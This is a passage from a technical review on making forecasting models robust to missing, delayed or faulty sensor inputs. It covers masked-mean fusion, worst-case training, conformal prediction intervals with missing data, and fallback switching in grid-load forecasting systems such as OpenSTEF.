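### Averaging or weighting the sources that arrive

When several sources describe the same conditions, the model can average whichever ones are available. A small network converts each source's readings into an embedding, a list of numbers of fixed length. If A is the set of sources present and e_i(x_i) is the embedding of source i, the main model receives

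h = (1/|A|) Σ e_i(x_i), over the sources i in A

Gauch and colleagues call this the masked mean. It needs no placeholder for a missing source, and the average stays on the same scale however many sources arrive.

The method suits sources that are close substitutes. In the earlier example, the outcome is x₁ + x₂, the two inputs each have variance 1, and their correlation is ρ. A linear model trained on complete data could use the embeddings 2x₁ and 2x₂, whose average is exactly x₁ + x₂. If x₂ is missing, the average becomes 2x₁, but the best forecast is (1 + ρ)x₁, so the excess loss is (1 − ρ)². Replacing x₂ with zero and keeping the original weights would give a forecast of x₁ and an excess loss of ρ².

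| Correlation between the inputs | Excess loss from averaging | Excess loss from inserting zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 |

Averaging is a good starting point for two estimates of the same day's rainfall, which are usually well correlated, but a poor one for a rainfall series and an unrelated temperature series. In either case, a network trained with gaps in its inputs can correct much of the error. For example, each embedding can include a constant that identifies its source, so later layers can adjust to whichever sources are present.

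Attention replaces the equal weights with learned ones:

weight of source i = exp(q · k_i) / Σ exp(q · k_j), over the sources j in A

The key k_i is a vector computed from source i, and the query q is a vector that describes the current case. If all the dot products q · k_i are equal, the result is the masked mean. Gauch and colleagues used the embeddings as keys and built the query from fixed facts about the river basin, the position in the history and flags for the available data products. The model could therefore learn to favour one data product in mountains and another on plains. But each data product's score depended only on its own readings and the query, so the model could not directly lower the score when those readings disagreed with the others.

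### The comparison on 531 rivers

Gauch and colleagues compared three methods on 531 US river basins: constants with flags, the masked mean and attention. They used three daily weather products, Daymet, Maurer and NLDAS, each with the same five variables: precipitation, solar radiation, minimum and maximum temperature, and vapour pressure. They trained LSTM networks on 1999–2008, tested them on 1989–1999 and repeated each training run with three random seeds.

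In their first experiment, Gauch and colleagues removed each product independently on each day, with a probability that ranged from 0 to 60% in steps of 10 points. At 60%, all three products were missing on about 22% of days. The three methods lost accuracy at roughly the same rate when measured by the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency. The researchers also used the Kling–Gupta efficiency, which combines correlation with errors in the average flow and its variability. The masked mean scored significantly better on this measure than constants with flags at every probability except 20%. Attention was generally the worst of the three, except at the highest probabilities.

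The experiment used a separately trained model for each rate of missing data, so its results are closer to an estimate of achievable error than to one model's degradation curve. An operator runs a single model while the outage rate changes from week to week, and the experiment does not show how a model trained with 10% of its data missing would perform with 60% missing.

In the second experiment, which is closer to operational use, Gauch and colleagues trained each model once, dropping both single days and whole products, and then tested it with one or two products missing throughout. They compared these models with ones trained specifically on the remaining products.

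With only one product left, these specialised models were usually better, but only very slightly. Compared with the masked mean and attention, their advantage had a Cohen's d below 0.1, where d is the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores. If the scores were normally distributed, a d of 0.1 would mean that a randomly chosen score from the better model beat one from the other model about 53% of the time. When only NLDAS remained, the specialised model was not significantly better than either method. Constants with flags tended to do worst. With two products left, the differences were even smaller, and Gauch and colleagues consider them unlikely to matter in most practical applications.

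The masked-mean model therefore had little excess loss when whole products were missing, and most of the accuracy it lost was unavoidable.

A third experiment treated NLDAS as a regional product, available only in 51 basins around the Ohio, Cumberland and Tennessee rivers. Models trained on all 531 basins, with NLDAS marked as missing elsewhere, made better predictions in those 51 basins than a model that never used NLDAS. A model trained only on the 51 basins, with all three products, was significantly better than the models that used attention or constants with flags, but not significantly better than the one that used the masked mean. Again, the practical differences were small.

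Attention had no advantage here because it had mostly learned to reproduce the masked mean, with weights close to one-third for each product in almost every basin. Gauch and colleagues suggest it might do better where the sources differ more in quality, since their three products were similarly good.

Google uses the masked mean in its operational flood model, where the four weather products differ more from one another than those in the study because only HRES and GraphCast extend into the coming week. The excess loss was very small on the 531 rivers, but it may be larger when HRES and GraphCast are both missing. The study also tested only missing data, and a wrong value not marked as missing would still enter the average.

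### Training against the worst pattern of gaps

Random dropout prepares a model for typical gaps, but an operator may care more about the most damaging ones. Stratigakos and Andrianesis train for those directly. Let α_j be 1 if input j is missing and 0 if it is present, and let U contain every pattern with at most γ missing inputs. The training problem is

min over θ of [ max over α in U of average loss( y, f(x(α); θ) ) ]

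where θ stands for the model's weights and x(α) is the input with zeros in place of missing values. At each training step, a search looks for the pattern that does the most damage to the current model, and the weights then move to reduce the error under that pattern.

With 24 inputs, there are about 16.8 million patterns of missing inputs, too many to check at every step. The search instead tries removing each remaining input, keeps the removal that raises the error most, and repeats until γ inputs are missing or the error stops rising. This takes at most 300 trials, but it can miss the worst pattern.

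A single set of weights trained this way is very conservative, because if every plant reading might disappear, the safest weights barely use the readings. In the experiments, the weights on all the readings fell close to zero, and the model relied on a constant and a weather-based production forecast that was always available.

**Weights that adjust.** To reduce this caution, Stratigakos and Andrianesis let the weights depend on what is missing. For a linear model,

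forecast = (w + Dα) · x(α)

where w contains the weights for complete data and each column of D contains the corrections for losing one input. With 24 plant readings, the weather-based forecast and a constant, this takes 650 parameters, compared with about 235 million for a separate linear model for every pattern. When the target plant's newest reading is missing, the corrections increase the weights on the weather-based forecast and on slightly older readings from that plant and a neighbour. Stratigakos and Andrianesis apply similar corrections to each layer of a neural network.

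This method adds together the corrections for each missing input, so it assumes that the effect of losing two inputs is the sum of the effects of losing each one separately. That is wrong when the two inputs are nearly identical. If only one is missing, the other can replace it, and the weights on the rest need not change. If both are missing, the model has to rely on a third input, but neither correction increases that input's weight.

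**Learned groups of patterns.** The second improvement divides the patterns of missing inputs into groups and trains separate weights for each group. For each group, the algorithm compares the error when only the inputs known to be missing are absent with the worst error any pattern in the group can cause. It then splits the group with the largest relative gap between these errors, separating patterns where one important input is present from those where it is missing.

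For forecasts 15 minutes ahead, the first split separated cases by whether the target plant's newest reading was available. Before the split, the worst-case squared error was about 60 times the error with complete data. When the reading was guaranteed to be available, the worst case was about 3.5 times the complete-data error. Later splits divided only the cases where the reading was missing, first by whether a neighbouring plant's newest reading was available.

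### Wind-power errors by horizon

Stratigakos and Andrianesis trained these methods on 15-minute data from the first half of 2018 and tested them on data from the second half. Eight plants within an area of about 55 by 80 km supplied the inputs, but all the results are for the 100 MW plant. The outages came from the two-state model described earlier and were unrelated to the power output.

Carrying the last value forward gave the lowest error when every gap lasted one step. Its error was close to that with complete data, and the models with ten learned groups were nearly as good. When outages averaged five or ten steps, carrying the last value forward did much worse, and the models with learned groups did best. The next table gives root mean squared errors. Its last column shows the linear model with adjustable weights and ten learned groups under the heaviest outages, which lasted ten steps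 on average and left two-thirds of readings missing.

| Horizon | Last value, complete data | Linear model, complete data | Neural network, complete data | Adaptive linear model, heavy outages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 3.51% | 2.58% | 2.76% | 8.14% |
| 1 hour | 9.91% | 7.97% | 8.29% | 11.34% |
| 2 hours | 15.51% | 12.12% | 11.69% | 14.51% |
| 4 hours | 23.83% | 16.73% | 14.74% | 18.44% |

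The heavy outages added 5.56 percentage points to the error at 15 minutes but 1.71 at four hours. The degradation ratio, measured in squared error, fell from about 10 to 1.2. Current output matters less at longer horizons, where the weather-based forecast contributes more. At two and four hours, the adaptive model with two-thirds of its readings missing was more accurate than a last-value forecast with complete data.

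The learned groups contributed much of this performance. Earlier work had used one set of weights for each possible number of missing inputs, or 25 sets here. Compared with those 25 sets, and averaged over all the outage settings, the ten learned groups reduced the adaptive linear model's error by 39% at 15 minutes, 22% at one hour, 8% at two hours and 7% at four. For the neural network, the reductions were 32%, 6%, 4% and 4%.

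The adaptive linear model needed only a few groups. At 15 minutes under the heaviest outages, its error with one group was 16.06%, worse than filling gaps with the last value. It needed two groups to beat filling and five to beat the 25 fixed sets. Its error was 7.51% with 20 groups and 7.43% with 100.

All of these results depend on the weather-based forecast always arriving. Stratigakos and Andrianesis consider this reasonable because providers issue such forecasts in batches, hours ahead. If the weather provider can also fail, a plant's operator would need to count this forecast among the inputs that may be missing.

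### Seven remedies for sensor faults

Most sensor faults in SensorFault-Bench come with no marker, so a forecaster cannot simply switch to other weights. Windmann and colleagues tested seven general remedies:

- Adversarial training changes each training input slightly, within a fixed limit, in the direction that most increases the model's error.
- Randomized training adds random noise to the training inputs.
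- Fault augmentation adds simulated sensor faults to the training data, of different kinds from those in the test.
- Ensembling combines the forecasts of several trained models.
- Randomized smoothing runs a trained model on several noisy copies of the input and averages the results after discarding the extremes.
- Adaptive robust loss reduces the influence of very large errors during training.
- Reversible instance normalization (RevIN) rescales each input window by its own mean and spread, then reverses the rescaling in the forecast.

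They applied each remedy to five models and compared each result with that of the same model without the remedy. They added RevIN to only four of the models because PatchTST already uses a similar rescaling. The table shows the change in the worst-fault degradation ratio, averaged over the models. Each range covers three random seeds, and negative numbers are improvements.

| Remedy | Beijing air | Wind turbine | ETTh1 | Traffic |
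|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | −0.34 to −0.14 | −0.10 to −0.03 | 0.00 | +0.01 to +0.02 |
| Randomized training | −0.37 to −0.15 | −0.06 to −0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 to +0.01 |
| Fault augmentation | −0.22 to +0.01 | −0.05 to +0.04 | 0.00 | −0.04 to −0.01 |
| Ensembling | −0.42 to +0.09 | −0.06 to −0.02 | −0.01 to 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Randomized smoothing | −0.04 to 0.00 | 0.00 to +0.01 | 0.00 | −0.02 |
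| Adaptive robust loss | −0.03 to +0.36 | +0.02 to +0.14 | −0.01 to 0.00 | −0.01 |
| RevIN | +0.04 to +0.10 | +0.04 to +0.14 | +0.12 to +0.13 | +0.27 to +0.29 |

No remedy helped on every dataset. Adversarial and randomized training worked best on the Beijing and wind-turbine data, where value faults such as noise did the most damage. This is probably because both methods train the model on slightly altered readings. They did little for ETTh1 and Traffic, where the worst faults were usually stuck or missing sensors. These faults can replace half a window or more with a single repeated value.

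Adversarial training slightly increased the degradation ratio on Traffic, but this increase overstates the harm. Clean error fell with all three seeds, and error during faults fell with two. For those two seeds, the ratio rose only because clean error fell by a larger proportion.

Fault augmentation consistently reduced degradation on Traffic. Its largest gain on the Beijing data came mostly from the unusually fragile version of PatchTST described earlier, whose ratio fell from 3.46 to 2.45. The other four models improved by an average of only 0.02 with that seed.

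Ensembling reduced error on clean inputs for every seed on all four datasets, and reduced error during faults in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and seed. It is a sensible choice when nobody knows which faults to expect, since its main drawback is the need to run several models.

RevIN made degradation worse everywhere, for a reason that a little algebra makes clear. Let m and s be a window's mean and spread, and let g be the network's output for the rescaled window:

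forecast = m + s · g( (x − m)/s )

If a faulty sensor adds b to every reading, the mean becomes m + b, while the spread s and the rescaled window stay the same. The forecast for that series therefore shifts by b, which adds b² to the mean squared error if the original forecast was unbiased. At the benchmark's maximum drift of 0.75 standard deviations, the extra error is 0.56. A stuck sensor also shrinks s, which flattens the forecast around the repeated value.

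RevIN's rescaling removes the level of a series before the network receives the data, so the network cannot learn to correct a uniform drift in a single series. If the process really has moved to a new level, the rescaling makes the forecast follow it correctly, which may be why RevIN improves clean accuracy on some datasets. Windmann and colleagues also suggest that altered window statistics explain the extra degradation, though their experiments don't isolate the cause.

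### When robustness costs clean accuracy

Robustness need not reduce accuracy on clean data if the software can detect the fault. When nothing is missing, the learned-group method of Stratigakos and Andrianesis uses the ordinary weights trained on complete data, so its clean error is unchanged by design. The river study offers weaker evidence. With no data missing, all three of its methods did about as well as a model that cannot handle gaps, but those versions had been trained without gaps. This shows that the extra components reduce accuracy little, but not how training on gaps affects it.

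The conflict arises when one set of weights has to handle both good and bad readings and nothing marks which are which. In the worked example, the best forecast from a fresh reading is 0.9 times that reading. If a share p of the training cases have extra noise with a variance of ⅓ and are not marked as noisy, the best single multiplier falls to 0.9 / (1 + p/3).

| Noisy share of training cases | Multiplier | Clean error | Error with noise |
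|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.190 | 0.460 |
| 10% | 0.87 | 0.191 | 0.444 |
| 50% | 0.77 | 0.207 | 0.405 |
| 100% | 0.68 | 0.241 | 0.393 |

Training only on noisy readings reduces the error on noisy readings by 0.067 but raises the error on clean readings by 0.051. A reliable marker of which readings are noisy would remove this trade-off, because the model could multiply clean readings by 0.90 and noisy ones by 0.68.

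Even without a marker, a model can gain a little robustness with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Training with 10% noisy cases gives about a quarter of the possible improvement and raises clean error by only 0.001. Clean error is at its minimum when the multiplier is 0.90, so a small change in the multiplier hardly affects it, while the error with noise falls immediately.

SensorFault-Bench's results allow a similar calculation for real data. The next table averages over the three seeds. Its last column gives the share of time faults must be present for the remedy's lower error during faults to offset its higher error without them. These shares are approximate because each model's error during faults comes from its own worst fault.

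| Remedy and dataset | Change in clean error | Change in fault-time error | Break-even share of time with faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, Beijing | +0.002 | −0.066 | 3% |
| Randomized training, Beijing | +0.024 | −0.045 | 35% |
| RevIN, ETTh1 | −0.045 | +0.010 | 81% |
| RevIN, Traffic | −0.059 | +0.086 | 41% |

The two training methods reduced the Beijing degradation ratio by almost the same amount, but adversarial training is a much better choice. It lowers average error if faults are present more than about 3% of the time, compared with 35% for randomized training. Most of the error that randomized training added on clean inputs came from one model, TSMixer.

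RevIN, by contrast, gives the lower average error when faults are rarer than the break-even share. On ETTh1 and Traffic, an operator with reliable sensors would probably use it despite its higher degradation ratio. The case for RevIN is stronger when faults are mild. When Windmann and colleagues gave more weight to mild faults, RevIN reduced error during faults by 0.029 on ETTh1 and by 0.002 on Traffic. An operator who cannot tolerate a large error during a rare, severe fault might still reject it, because average error is then the wrong criterion.

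On the wind-turbine data, adversarial training reduced both clean error (by about 0.005) and fault-time error (by about 0.028), so a developer would have reason to use it even without expecting any faults.

Developers can also gain robustness by changing how they choose between trained versions. When Windmann and colleagues selected the fault-augmented models on damaged rather than clean validation data, the average reduction in the degradation ratio on the Beijing data grew from 0.039 to 0.090, and clean error fell slightly. On Traffic, the reduction grew from 0.025 to 0.065, but the 0.013 improvement in clean error seen with clean-data selection disappeared.

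## Warning users and switching to a fallback

Users notice when a forecasting model stops issuing forecasts, and they look for another source. If the model instead keeps issuing forecasts that have become much less accurate, users have no reason to stop relying on them and can lose more than if they had received none.

### The cost of an unmarked bad forecast

In the worked example, the model's errors with fresh data have a standard deviation of 0.44, so its 90% interval extends 0.72 to either side of the forecast. If the interval is not adjusted for delays, it stays this wide while the errors grow. When the data are 12 hours late, the errors have a standard deviation of 1.16 and the interval contains only 46% of outcomes.

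| Hours late | Outcomes inside the model's 90% interval | Half-width of the model's interval | Half-width the best forecast needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 77% | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 63% | 0.72 | 1.24 |
| 6 | 54% | 0.72 | 1.44 |
| 12 | 46% | 0.72 | 1.59 |
| 24 | 42% | 0.72 | 1.64 |

Suppose a grid operator uses a forecast of electricity demand and holds enough power to meet the top of the forecast interval. Each unit held costs 1 and each unit of shortfall costs 20, so a 5% chance of shortfall is the cheapest choice. Measured from average demand, the expected cost per hour is 0.90 with fresh data and 4.54 with data 12 hours late. If the forecaster had stopped issuing forecasts, the operator could have used the long-run average and its 90% interval instead, at a cost of 2.06. A forecast issued without a warning costs more than this once the data are three hours late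 (2.30), although its mean squared error stays below that of the average until the delay reaches seven hours.

*SPLICE* (2026), a method for filling gaps in electricity-load records, aims for a minimum coverage because, according to the paper, intervals that are too narrow "understate risk precisely where reserve and dispatch decisions are ...".

Overall coverage can hide poor coverage during long sensor outages. In *When Sensors Fail*, Huang and Chang (2026) measured the coverage of 90% intervals from a GRU network on traffic and air-quality records. They separately measured coverage for sensors that had been silent for more than 12 readings, which is longer than the network's input window. On one air-quality dataset, coverage was 91.8% overall but 57.5% in these long gaps. On a larger dataset that shares stations with it, the figures were 91.9% and 79.3%.

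On a set of traffic records, Huang and Chang could score only 7.6% of the forecasts made in long gaps, because a sensor that is down often fails to record the outcome too. Coverage among the scored forecasts was 86.4%, but without assumptions about the rest, the true coverage could be anywhere from 7% to 99%. They also ran 30 stricter statistical audits that allow for dependence between sensors and hours; 26 were inconclusive and four had no outcomes to score.

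### Models that widen their own intervals

A developer can give the model information about the fault and train it to predict quantiles instead of a single value. For the quantile at level q, the training loss is q times the size of the error when the outcome is above the prediction and 1 − q times the size of the error when it is below. The expected loss is lowest when a share q of outcomes fall below the prediction. If the training data include many different delays and the model receives the data's age as an input, it can learn the widths in the last column of the table.

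The t0 model does something similar for gaps. It uses missing-value flags, leaves missing readings out of its scaling, and outputs quantiles. But Meyer and colleagues report that t0-alpha outputs only five quantiles, from the 10th to the 90th percentile, and that its software returns the nearest one for any request outside that range. A user who asks for the 99th percentile gets the 90th-percentile forecast, which outcomes exceed about 11% of the time even with complete inputs. Its successor, t0-beta, outputs 21 quantiles, up to the 99th percentile.

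Giving a model flags for missing values does not always make its prediction intervals widen enough. In *Conformal Prediction with Missing Values*, Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks to predict quantiles from ten correlated inputs, with flags for the 20% of values that were missing. With 500 training cases, the intervals hardly widened as more inputs went missing, so coverage fell. Coverage improved with more training data, and the paper proves that a sufficiently flexible method reaches the right coverage as the data grow without limit.

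### Conformal prediction for each pattern of gaps

Conformal prediction sets intervals from a model's past errors, and its guarantee holds however poor the model is. The simplest version has four steps:

1. Fit the model on one part of the data.
2. Record its absolute errors on n other cases, called the calibration set.
3. Rank these errors from smallest to largest and take the one at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, where α is 0.1 for a 90% interval.
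4. Extend each new forecast by that amount in both directions.

The interval contains the outcome with probability at least 1 − α if the new case and the calibration cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution. Zaffran and colleagues prove that this guarantee still holds when missing inputs are filled in, regardless of why they are missing.

However, it is an average over all patterns of gaps. Fan, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction*, simulated ten inputs, filled the gaps and calibrated as above. Coverage was 90.6% on average but 61.8% for the worst of the 1,024 patterns.

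Calibrating each pattern separately would solve this if every pattern had enough past cases. A 90% interval needs at least nine, because with fewer the required position is beyond the end of the list, which makes the interval infinitely wide. Even with nine, there is a 13% chance (0.8⁹) that the interval's true coverage is below 80%. If 24 inputs each fail independently 10% of the time, a particular pair is missing on its own in about 0.1% of cases, so collecting nine hourly cases takes just over a year.

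Zaffran and colleagues get more use out of the same data by deliberately deleting inputs. Their first method, CP-MDA-Exact, selects the calibration cases that have every input the new case has. It then deletes any extra inputs, so that each selected case lacks exactly the same inputs as the new one, and calibrates on the result. A complete record can therefore be used for any pattern of missing inputs, but often few cases qualify. If each of ten inputs is independently missing 20% of the time and the new case lacks one, about 13% of the calibration cases can be used. With 100 inputs, of which the new case lacks 20, practically none can.

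CP-MDA-Nested keeps all the calibration cases. For each one, it adds the new case's gaps and makes a temporary forecast for the new case with the same combined gaps. Many of these forecasts use fewer inputs than are available, so the final interval tends to be too wide.

Both guarantees require that the gaps are completely random and carry no extra information about the outcome. CP-MDA-Nested also needs uncertainty never to fall as more inputs go missing. Some assumptions of this sort are unavoidable, as Zaffran, Josse and colleagues (2024) show in *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification with Missing Covariates*. Let P be the frequency of a pattern. Any method that guarantees coverage for every pattern, without assumptions about the gaps, must give an infinitely wide interval for that pattern with probability of at least

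1 − α − P√(n + 1)

For a pattern that occurs once in a thousand cases, with 1,000 past cases and a 90% target, this is 87%. In simulations, their generalised version of the two methods kept its coverage when the gaps depended on the inputs. It lost coverage when the gaps were direct evidence about the outcome, unless the filled-in values were accurate enough. A gap could be such evidence if the storm being forecast caused the gauge to fail.

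Later methods relax the assumption of random gaps. Fan, Park and colleagues fill gaps in the calibration data with random draws, then delete the inputs that the new case lacks. They weight each calibration case by how much more likely it is among real cases with the same missing inputs than among the filled ones. With exact weights, the guarantee holds whatever causes the gaps, and in the ten-input simulation the intervals were about 30% narrower than those of CP-MDA-Nested. In practice the weights must be estimated, and with 100 inputs the weighted method covered about 88% of outcomes instead of the intended 90%. A variant that uses the weights to select cases covered 91%.

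*Beyond Imputation* (Fan, Vo and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that works without filling in missing inputs. It can guarantee coverage for all cases that lack a given input, or for each pattern of missing inputs that appears in the calibration set. An operator facing a new combination of failures has only an approximate guarantee.

### Intervals that adapt to recent misses

Successive hours of an outage are not exchangeable with ordinary hours. In simulations described in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025), the coverage of the standard method fell to about 84% after an abrupt change, while adaptive conformal inference stayed near 90%. The adaptive method corrects α after each outcome:

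α(t + 1) = α(t) + γ(α − miss(t))

Here miss(t) is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, and γ sets how fast α(t) adjusts. Suppose γ is 0.01 in the worked example and the data suddenly become 12 hours late. At first 54% of outcomes fall outside the interval, so α(t) drops by about 0.004 an hour, and the interval takes about a day or longer to become wide enough. The method also needs a steady supply of outcomes, which a failed sensor may not provide.

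Separate calibration is faster for delays that the software can measure. A developer can artificially delay archived inputs by each number of hours and record the forecast errors, which gives thousands of calibration cases for every delay. These cases are representative only if real delays are unrelated to conditions such as storms.

Even a well-calibrated interval's guarantee may not hold when an alarm prompts people to look at it. *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (2026) points out that the usual guarantees apply to a single time, whereas streaming data often trigger the decision themselves.

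### Detecting faults at run time

A freshness check compares the time of the newest reading with the current time. The *Forecasting* page of OpenSTEF, an open-source system that forecasts load on electricity grids, describes an optional column that supports this check by recording when each row of data became available. The check misses old readings that software reissues under a new timestamp, so operators also need to check the values.

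OpenSTEF's *Reliability and Fallback Strategies* page describes a check for stuck values. Its example configuration sets a 24-hour threshold and looks only for zeros, so a meter stuck at 42 MW would pass unless the operator changed a setting. A long threshold makes sense for solar plants, which produce nothing at night. But in the worked example, a stuck sensor makes the model less accurate than the long-run average after seven hours, so a 24-hour threshold would leave the model in use for another 17 hours.

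A second check requires a minimum share of the input data to be present, 50% by default. The page's example gives load twice the weight of either temperature or wind speed. If the share is a weighted average, losing the entire load series would leave it at exactly 50%, which still passes. The check also does not distinguish old gaps from missing recent readings, so it cannot replace the freshness check.

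Comparing related sensors can expose plausible but wrong values. If two sensors each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, the best linear estimate of one from the other has an error with a standard deviation of 0.44. If one sensor drifts by 0.75, an alarm set at three standard deviations of that error would catch the drift from a single comparison only 10% of the time, and would give about 24 false alarms a year on hourly data. Averaging 12 independent comparisons would catch it more than 99% of the time. Successive hourly errors are usually correlated, so a real check would need more than 12. A third sensor is needed to show which of the two is wrong, and it can't do so if the same cause affects several sensors at once.

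How strong the evidence should be before an operator switches depends on what each mistake costs. In the worked example, switching to the long-run average when nothing is wrong raises the squared error from 0.19 to 1, a loss of 0.81. Keeping the model when the data are 12 hours late costs 0.35. If p is the probability of a fault given the alarm, switching reduces the expected error only when

0.35p > 0.81(1 − p)

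which requires p above 70%. For the grid operator, a false alarm costs 1.16 and a missed fault 2.47, so 32% is enough. Suppose faults are present in 1% of hours, and a check catches 95% of them but also flags 1% of healthy hours. About 49% of its alarms are then real. The grid operator should switch at such an alarm, while a user who cares only about squared error should wait for more evidence.

### An ordered set of fallbacks

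According to LF Energy, the foundation that hosts OpenSTEF, the system produces forecasts at hundreds of grid locations for the network operator Alliander. Its documentation sets out this order:

1. Use the main model. If it needs the load from seven days ago and that value is missing, use the value from 14 days ago.
2. If the data fail a check or the model cannot run, repeat last week's load.
3. Where last week's load is missing, use the load from two weeks ago.
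4. If that is missing too, issue no forecast.

The weekly repeat is a sensible second choice because it needs neither weather data nor recent readings. An outage affects it a week later, when the missing hours are the ones it would repeat, but the 14-day value can be used instead.

OpenSTEF labels every fallback forecast so that people can later tell which forecasts a decision was based on. The documentation also advises operators to log the reason for each switch and monitor the share of forecasts that come from the fallback, since a sudden rise suggests a problem with the data supply.

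OpenSTEF's *BaseCaseForecaster* page explains that the fallback's intervals come from the standard deviation of the repeated load at each hour. This measures how much the load varied, which may differ from the error of using last week's load for this week, so an operator should check the intervals' coverage separately. The example configuration forecasts zero when a sensor is stuck, which is right if the site has shut down but badly wrong if only the meter has failed.

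No single order of fallbacks is best for every fault. If only the weather data fail, a model trained to work without them may well be more accurate than a forecast that repeats last week's values. Operators can measure each fallback's error under each common fault and rank the fallbacks for that fault accordingly.

### When to switch

If the operator can measure the severity s, the simplest rule is to switch when the main model's error E(s) rises above the fallback's error B(s). In the worked example, the two error curves cross between six and seven hours, so the operator switches at seven hours, which is the model's breakdown severity.

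With a delay that wavers between six and seven hours, this rule would switch back and forth all day, and each switch would typically move the forecast by 0.9 standard deviations of the series. A margin m prevents this:

- Leave the main model when E(s) > B(s) + m.
- Return to it when E(s) < B(s) − m.

With m = 0.1, the operator switches to the fallback at eight hours and back to the model at five. Between these points, using the worse of the two forecasts adds at most 0.05 to the squared error. Test results only estimate the two curves, so a margin of about twice the standard error of their difference also avoids switches caused by noise in the test.

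The curves should measure what matters to the user. For the grid operator, the unmarked forecast becomes more expensive than the average at a delay of three hours. If the model's interval had the right width at every delay, its cost would be 2.06 times the standard deviation of its errors, and it would not become more expensive than the average until seven hours. Correct intervals would keep the model useful for four more hours of delay with the same central forecast.

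When the delay is known, shifting gradually from the model's forecast to the fallback is better than switching all at once. In the worked example, the best possible forecast is a weighted average that gives the model's forecast a weight of 0.9^d, where d is the delay in hours, and gives the rest to the long-run average. At a delay of seven hours, the model's weight is 48%, and the combination has a lower error than either forecast alone. A hard switch is necessary when the model cannot run or when nobody can tell how severe the fault is.

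### Returning to the main model

When a feed returns, the operator should apply the switching rule to the current inputs, including any gap that remains in the model's history. Late readings can fill part of that gap. Running the main model in the background during the outage lets the operator compare its forecasts with outcomes before switching back to it.

Some feeds fail again soon after they return, so operators often wait for a run of good readings before switching back to the model. In the worked example, each unnecessary hour on the long-run average adds 0.81 to the error, more than twice the 0.35 that the average removes per hour when data are 12 hours late. A short wait is reasonable in that case, but a long one would need evidence that the feed often fails again.

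Adaptive intervals also recover slowly after a fault. With γ at 0.01, each outcome inside the interval raises α(t) by only 0.001, so if the fault pushed α(t) to zero, the intervals would stay too wide for about 100 hours. Restoring the stored pre-fault value of α(t) when the fault ends avoids this.

Automatic retraining can prolong the effects of a fault. OpenSTEF's example code starts retraining when a model's scores fall below a threshold. If faulty inputs caused the low scores, the new model would learn from those inputs unless the operator first removed or marked the affected period.

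### When to issue no forecast

An operator has to withhold the forecast if every fallback lacks its inputs. Withholding can also be better when users have a safe default. Suppose the grid operator could hold the maximum reserve at a cost of 3 an hour. The unmarked forecast from data 12 hours late costs 4.54, so the grid operator would be better off without it. With a correct interval, however, a forecast is worth using until the standard deviation of its errors exceeds 1.45. The standard deviation of the model's errors never exceeds 1.35, however late the data are, so in this example the forecast is worth withholding only if its interval is wrong.

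According to OpenSTEF's documentation, a missing forecast is often worse than an imperfect one in grid operations, because dispatch and market bids follow fixed schedules. Users therefore need to agree on a default before the first outage. The system should also send an explicit error message in place of the forecast, since other software may read a blank as zero.

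## Deciding whether a system is fit for service

A degradation curve gives the error at each severity but not how often each severity occurs. Meyer's performability measure combines the two for computers that lose processors, and the same calculation works for a forecasting model whose data arrive late.

### Weighting the curve by frequency and cost

If π(s) is the share of hours spent at severity s, then

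expected error = Σ π(s) E(s)

In the worked example, suppose readings in the operator's log were on time in 96% of hours, 3 hours late in 3% and 12 hours late in 1%. The table compares the best possible forecaster with a delay-blind model, which treats every reading as fresh.

| Delay | Share of hours | Best forecaster's error | Delay-blind model's error | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
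| None | 96% | 0.190 | 0.190 | 0 |
| 3 hours | 3% | 0.570 | 0.629 | 0.0018 |
| 12 hours | 1% | 0.935 | 1.352 | 0.0042 |
| All hours | 100% | 0.209 | 0.215 | 0.0060 |

The overall gap is only 3%, which many developers would ignore. But when the delay is 12 hours, the delay-blind model's error is 45% above the best forecaster's, and higher than the long-run average's error of 1. Those hours are so rare that they have little effect on the overall average.

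The gap is larger if errors during long outages cost more, for example because long outages tend to come in storms, when a grid has little spare power. With c(s) as the cost of a unit of error at severity s, the quantity to compare is

expected cost = Σ π(s) c(s) E(s)

If errors cost 20 times as much during the 12-hour delays, the expected cost is 0.387 for the best forecaster and 0.472 for the delay-blind model, a gap of about 22%. The 1% of hours with these delays then accounts for 57% of the delay-blind model's cost. Forecasting the long-run average during these delays would lower that model's cost to 0.401 and the gap to 4%, without retraining.

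Windmann and colleagues score each forecaster on its worst kind of fault, because a low average across all eight kinds could hide a severe failure in one. That is reasonable for a benchmark, since its designers don't know how often each fault will occur at a particular site. For an operator, the drawback is that a weekly fault counts as much as one that happens every ten years.

Fault frequencies estimated from an operator's log are often uncertain. Suppose the 12-hour delays come in spells of 36 hours, and a three-year log contains seven of them. If spells start independently, a 95% interval for the expected number is roughly 3 to 14, so the true share of hours could be between 0.4% and 2%, and the cost gap between 12% and 29%. For a fault that never occurred in T years of records, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/T a year. Five years without a particular failure are therefore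 compatible with a rate as high as one every 20 months.

### Limiting bad months and large misses

An operator can also use performability to limit bad periods. Suppose the operator wants the expected error in each 30-day month, given that month's delays, to be at most 0.25. If the 3-hour delays are spread evenly, the delay-blind model exceeds this limit in any month with more than 29 hours of 12-hour delay, compared with 7.2 hours in the average month.

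How often the model exceeds the limit depends on how the hours with long delays are grouped. If they come in 6-hour spells that start at random, the model exceeds the limit only in months with at least five spells, which are fewer than 1% of months. If they come in 36-hour spells, one spell is enough, and the model exceeds the limit in 18% of months, or about two a year. The model's long-run average error is 0.215 in both cases.

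The best forecaster can tolerate inputs that arrive 12 hours late for a total of almost 47 hours a month. If each spell of delay lasts 36 hours, it exceeds the limit only when two spells fall in the same month, which happens in 1.8% of months. Two forecasters whose average errors differ by 3% therefore differ tenfold in how often they exceed the limit.

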